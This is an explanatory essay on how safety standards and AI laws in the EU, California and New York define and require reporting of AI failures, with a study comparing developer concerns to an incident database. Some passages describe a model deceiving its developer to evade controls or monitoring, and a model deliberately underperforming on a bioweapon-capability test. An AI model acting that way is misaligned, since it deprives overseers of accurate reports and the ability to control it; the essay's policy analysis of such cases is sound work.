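ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, meaning that it fails or does something its designers did not intend. A braking computer malfunctions if it loses power, or if a programmer typed 3 meters instead of 30. A camera system that works as designed but cannot pick out a cyclist against a low sun is not malfunctioning, so the standard does not cover that hazard.

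ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the danger a car can pose even when nothing malfunctions. Its term for the cause is a "functional insufficiency", which means either that the specification leaves out a situation the car will meet or that the sensors or algorithms cannot handle one. Uber's car in Tempe arguably had both problems, since its design did not account for jaywalking and its software never recognized Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. The standard therefore covers both the specification problems that a requirements engineer would point to and the performance problems that a machine learning researcher would, provided that they lead to a hazard.

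It can be hard to decide which standard applies to a learned component. If a detector misses children because the people who labelled its training images overlooked some of the children in them, an engineer could call the cause a development mistake, like the typing error, or insufficient performance. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers both kinds of cause. It also gives guidance on managing training data and on arguing, much as a safety case does, that the AI is safe enough.

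UL 3115, a 2026 document from the product safety organization UL, covers both physical products such as medical devices and purely digital ones such as customer service chatbots, according to Gao and colleagues. Its topics include robustness, privacy, bias and transparency, and companies are supposed to use it alongside the existing standards for each product. A biased chatbot can therefore be a product safety problem under UL 3115, though not under the narrower definition in IEC 61508.

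All these documents help engineers prevent failures. Whether anyone outside the company hears about a failure depends mostly on the law.

### Harm and accuracy in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. In the current text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system's malfunction or other incident counts as serious if it causes one of these results, even indirectly:

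- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is close to how safety engineers think, and the Act also defines risk as they do. But an event counts as a serious incident only if harm has already happened, whereas a safety engineer would also want to hear about near misses.

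Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply the definition of a serious incident. Under the guidance, a system malfunctions if it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. Examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, but the provider has to report them only if they lead to one of the harms listed in the definition. The link can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment.

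The draft would exclude harm due to "unexpected errors" by users, although safety engineers generally expect users to make errors and design for them. It does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the scope of this exclusion would largely depend on which errors a company ought to have foreseen. The draft would also limit reports of rights violations to significant ones on a large scale, a condition that is not in the Act itself. The Commission explains that authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The hiring tool that marks women down would still qualify, because one of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender. As of July 2026, the Commission had not published a final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

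Article 15 of the Act uses machine learning researchers' idea of failure. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. A provider can break this rule before anyone is harmed. But the article sets no numerical threshold, and a provider that discovers a drop in accuracy does not have to report it under Article 73 unless it leads to harm.

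These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 15 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring, education and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally does not have to meet these duties unless its design later changes significantly.

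The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone Article 73, which has therefore formally applied since August 2, 2026. However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. Companies therefore probably will not have to file reports until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Deception in California and New York

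California's SB 53, which covers frontier models, includes a concern of alignment researchers in its definition of a "critical safety incident". A California State Assembly analysis lists four kinds of incident. Three involve harm: death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights (the internal numbers set during training), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

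The fourth kind requires no harm. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out, must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same four categories, but the New York State Senate's text of an earlier version counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording did not require deception and was closer to the broad idea of a system pursuing something nobody asked for. It was also vague, because a useful agent takes many steps that its user never requested. The amended wording is easier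 to apply, but it may no longer cover a model that openly ignores its instructions and hurts nobody.

| Duty | Applies from | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: serious incidents with high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 formally; December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 in practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a violation affecting several countries | National market surveillance authority |
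| EU: serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU: accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | None | Nobody |
| California: critical safety incidents | January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if someone may be about to die | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York: critical safety incidents | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

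An incident report filed in New York must also state whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. This matters because a developer may use its most capable models for months before anyone outside the company can.

### What the public reports and what developers worry about

Members of the public voluntarily submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, usually with links to news coverage, and editors compile them. Gao and colleagues say the database covers harms and near-harms from AI systems in real use.

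Gao and colleagues' definition of an AI failure draws on the database but is narrower in two ways. It requires immediate harm, so a near miss would not count. It also requires the AI component to do something unintended, incorrect or unsafe, or an attacker to exploit a weakness in it. One incident in the database concerns an automated system that dismissed employees without human oversight. The software may have done what the employer wanted, in which case it harmed people but did not fail under this definition. Gao and colleagues still classified all 874 incidents in the database as of January 2025, so in practice they used its wider rule.

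They compared these incidents with the concerns of downstream developers, who build products on models that others have trained. They interviewed 16 developers and surveyed 86 people with experience of such projects. The survey respondents rated the importance of each problem from 1 to 5.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it | Average survey rating | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 of 16 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
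| Unreliable behavior | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Problems in pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Poor data storage and handling | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |

(An incident can belong to several categories.) The three problems that developers rated most important together account for only about a tenth of the incidents. Gao and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because the database shows what users see. It mostly records symptoms, while the developers were also thinking about causes. A newspaper, for example, can report that a chatbot insulted someone but can rarely trace the insult to particular training examples.

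Gao and colleagues also conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse, because they rated irresponsible use lowest in importance although it was involved in almost a third of incidents. The ratings are weak evidence for this because they range only from 4.21 to 4.56, so developers considered every problem very important. The interviews are better evidence, since only six of the 16 developers raised irresponsible use unprompted.

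The study's definition also limited what developers could discuss. When interviewees raised indirect harms, such as carbon emissions or a superintelligence replacing humanity, the interviewer steered them back to concrete technical failures. This kept the interviews on topic, but it means readers cannot infer whether developers fear an AI takeover from its absence in the table.

### Three events

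Suppose three things happen once all these laws fully apply. A self-driving car injures a cyclist because its cameras perform poorly in low sun, although no component is faulty. A language model deceives its developer during a test, but nobody is harmed. A hospital's diagnostic classifier becomes less accurate for one group of patients.

| Must anyone report it? | Car | Deceptive model | Classifier |
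|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, vehicles have their own rules | Probably not, because there is no harm | Only if it violates rights on a large scale; to a national authority |
| California and New York | No | Possibly; to the state office | No |
| Rules for the product | Probably; to the vehicle regulator | None | If it harmed patients or might have; to the medical device regulator |
| AI Incident Database | Voluntary, and likely if the press covers it | Voluntary, and unlikely | Voluntary, and only if someone notices |

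The crash is outside the scope of ISO 26262 but is a standard example of what ISO 21448 covers. Article 73 of the AI Act, on serious incidents, does not cover the crash even though it injured someone. The European Commission explains that the article does not apply to AI in motor vehicles, aircraft and some other products, because the EU considers the laws specific to those products sufficient. The California and New York laws would not apply either, since a driving system is unlikely to be a frontier model, which takes more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. There would probably still be an official record of the crash. In 2021, for example, the US road safety regulator NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, whether or not anything had malfunctioned.

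Whether anyone must report the deceptive model depends on the kind of test. California's law does not require a report if the developer set up the test to tempt the model into deceiving it, however alarming the result. That exception would not obviously apply if the model deliberately did badly on a test of whether it could help design a biological weapon, because that test was not designed to provoke deception. The developer would then have to decide whether the test counts as one of its "controls or monitoring" and whether the result shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A hidden ability to help make weapons could well raise the risk that much.

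A good argument for that exception is that developers might test less if every successful test led to a report. But deliberate tests are among the best ways to catch deception, so the state may never hear about some of the clearest evidence. In the EU, the Act does not cover testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions, and there would be no harm to report anyway. Developers also cannot report deception they have not detected, whatever the law requires.

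The classifier could cause more harm than either of the others and still leave no record. If it is a medical device, the AI Act requires a report only for a violation of fundamental rights. The Commission's example is an identification system that often misidentifies people of one ethnic group, so by analogy a classifier that often misses a disease in patients of one ethnic group might qualify. If it instead misses the disease in patients scanned on a new machine, that is not discrimination in the legal sense, and only the medical device rules apply. Those rules are wider in one respect, because they also cover incidents that might have seriously harmed a patient but did not.

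But someone has to notice the problem before anyone can report it. If the group makes up 5% of patients and accuracy for them falls from 90% to 70%, accuracy for all patients falls only from 90% to 89%. A provider that promised 88% overall accuracy in its documents would still be meeting that figure. Each missed diagnosis would look like an ordinary mistake, so neither the hospital nor a newspaper would have reason to report a pattern unless someone had measured accuracy for that group separately.
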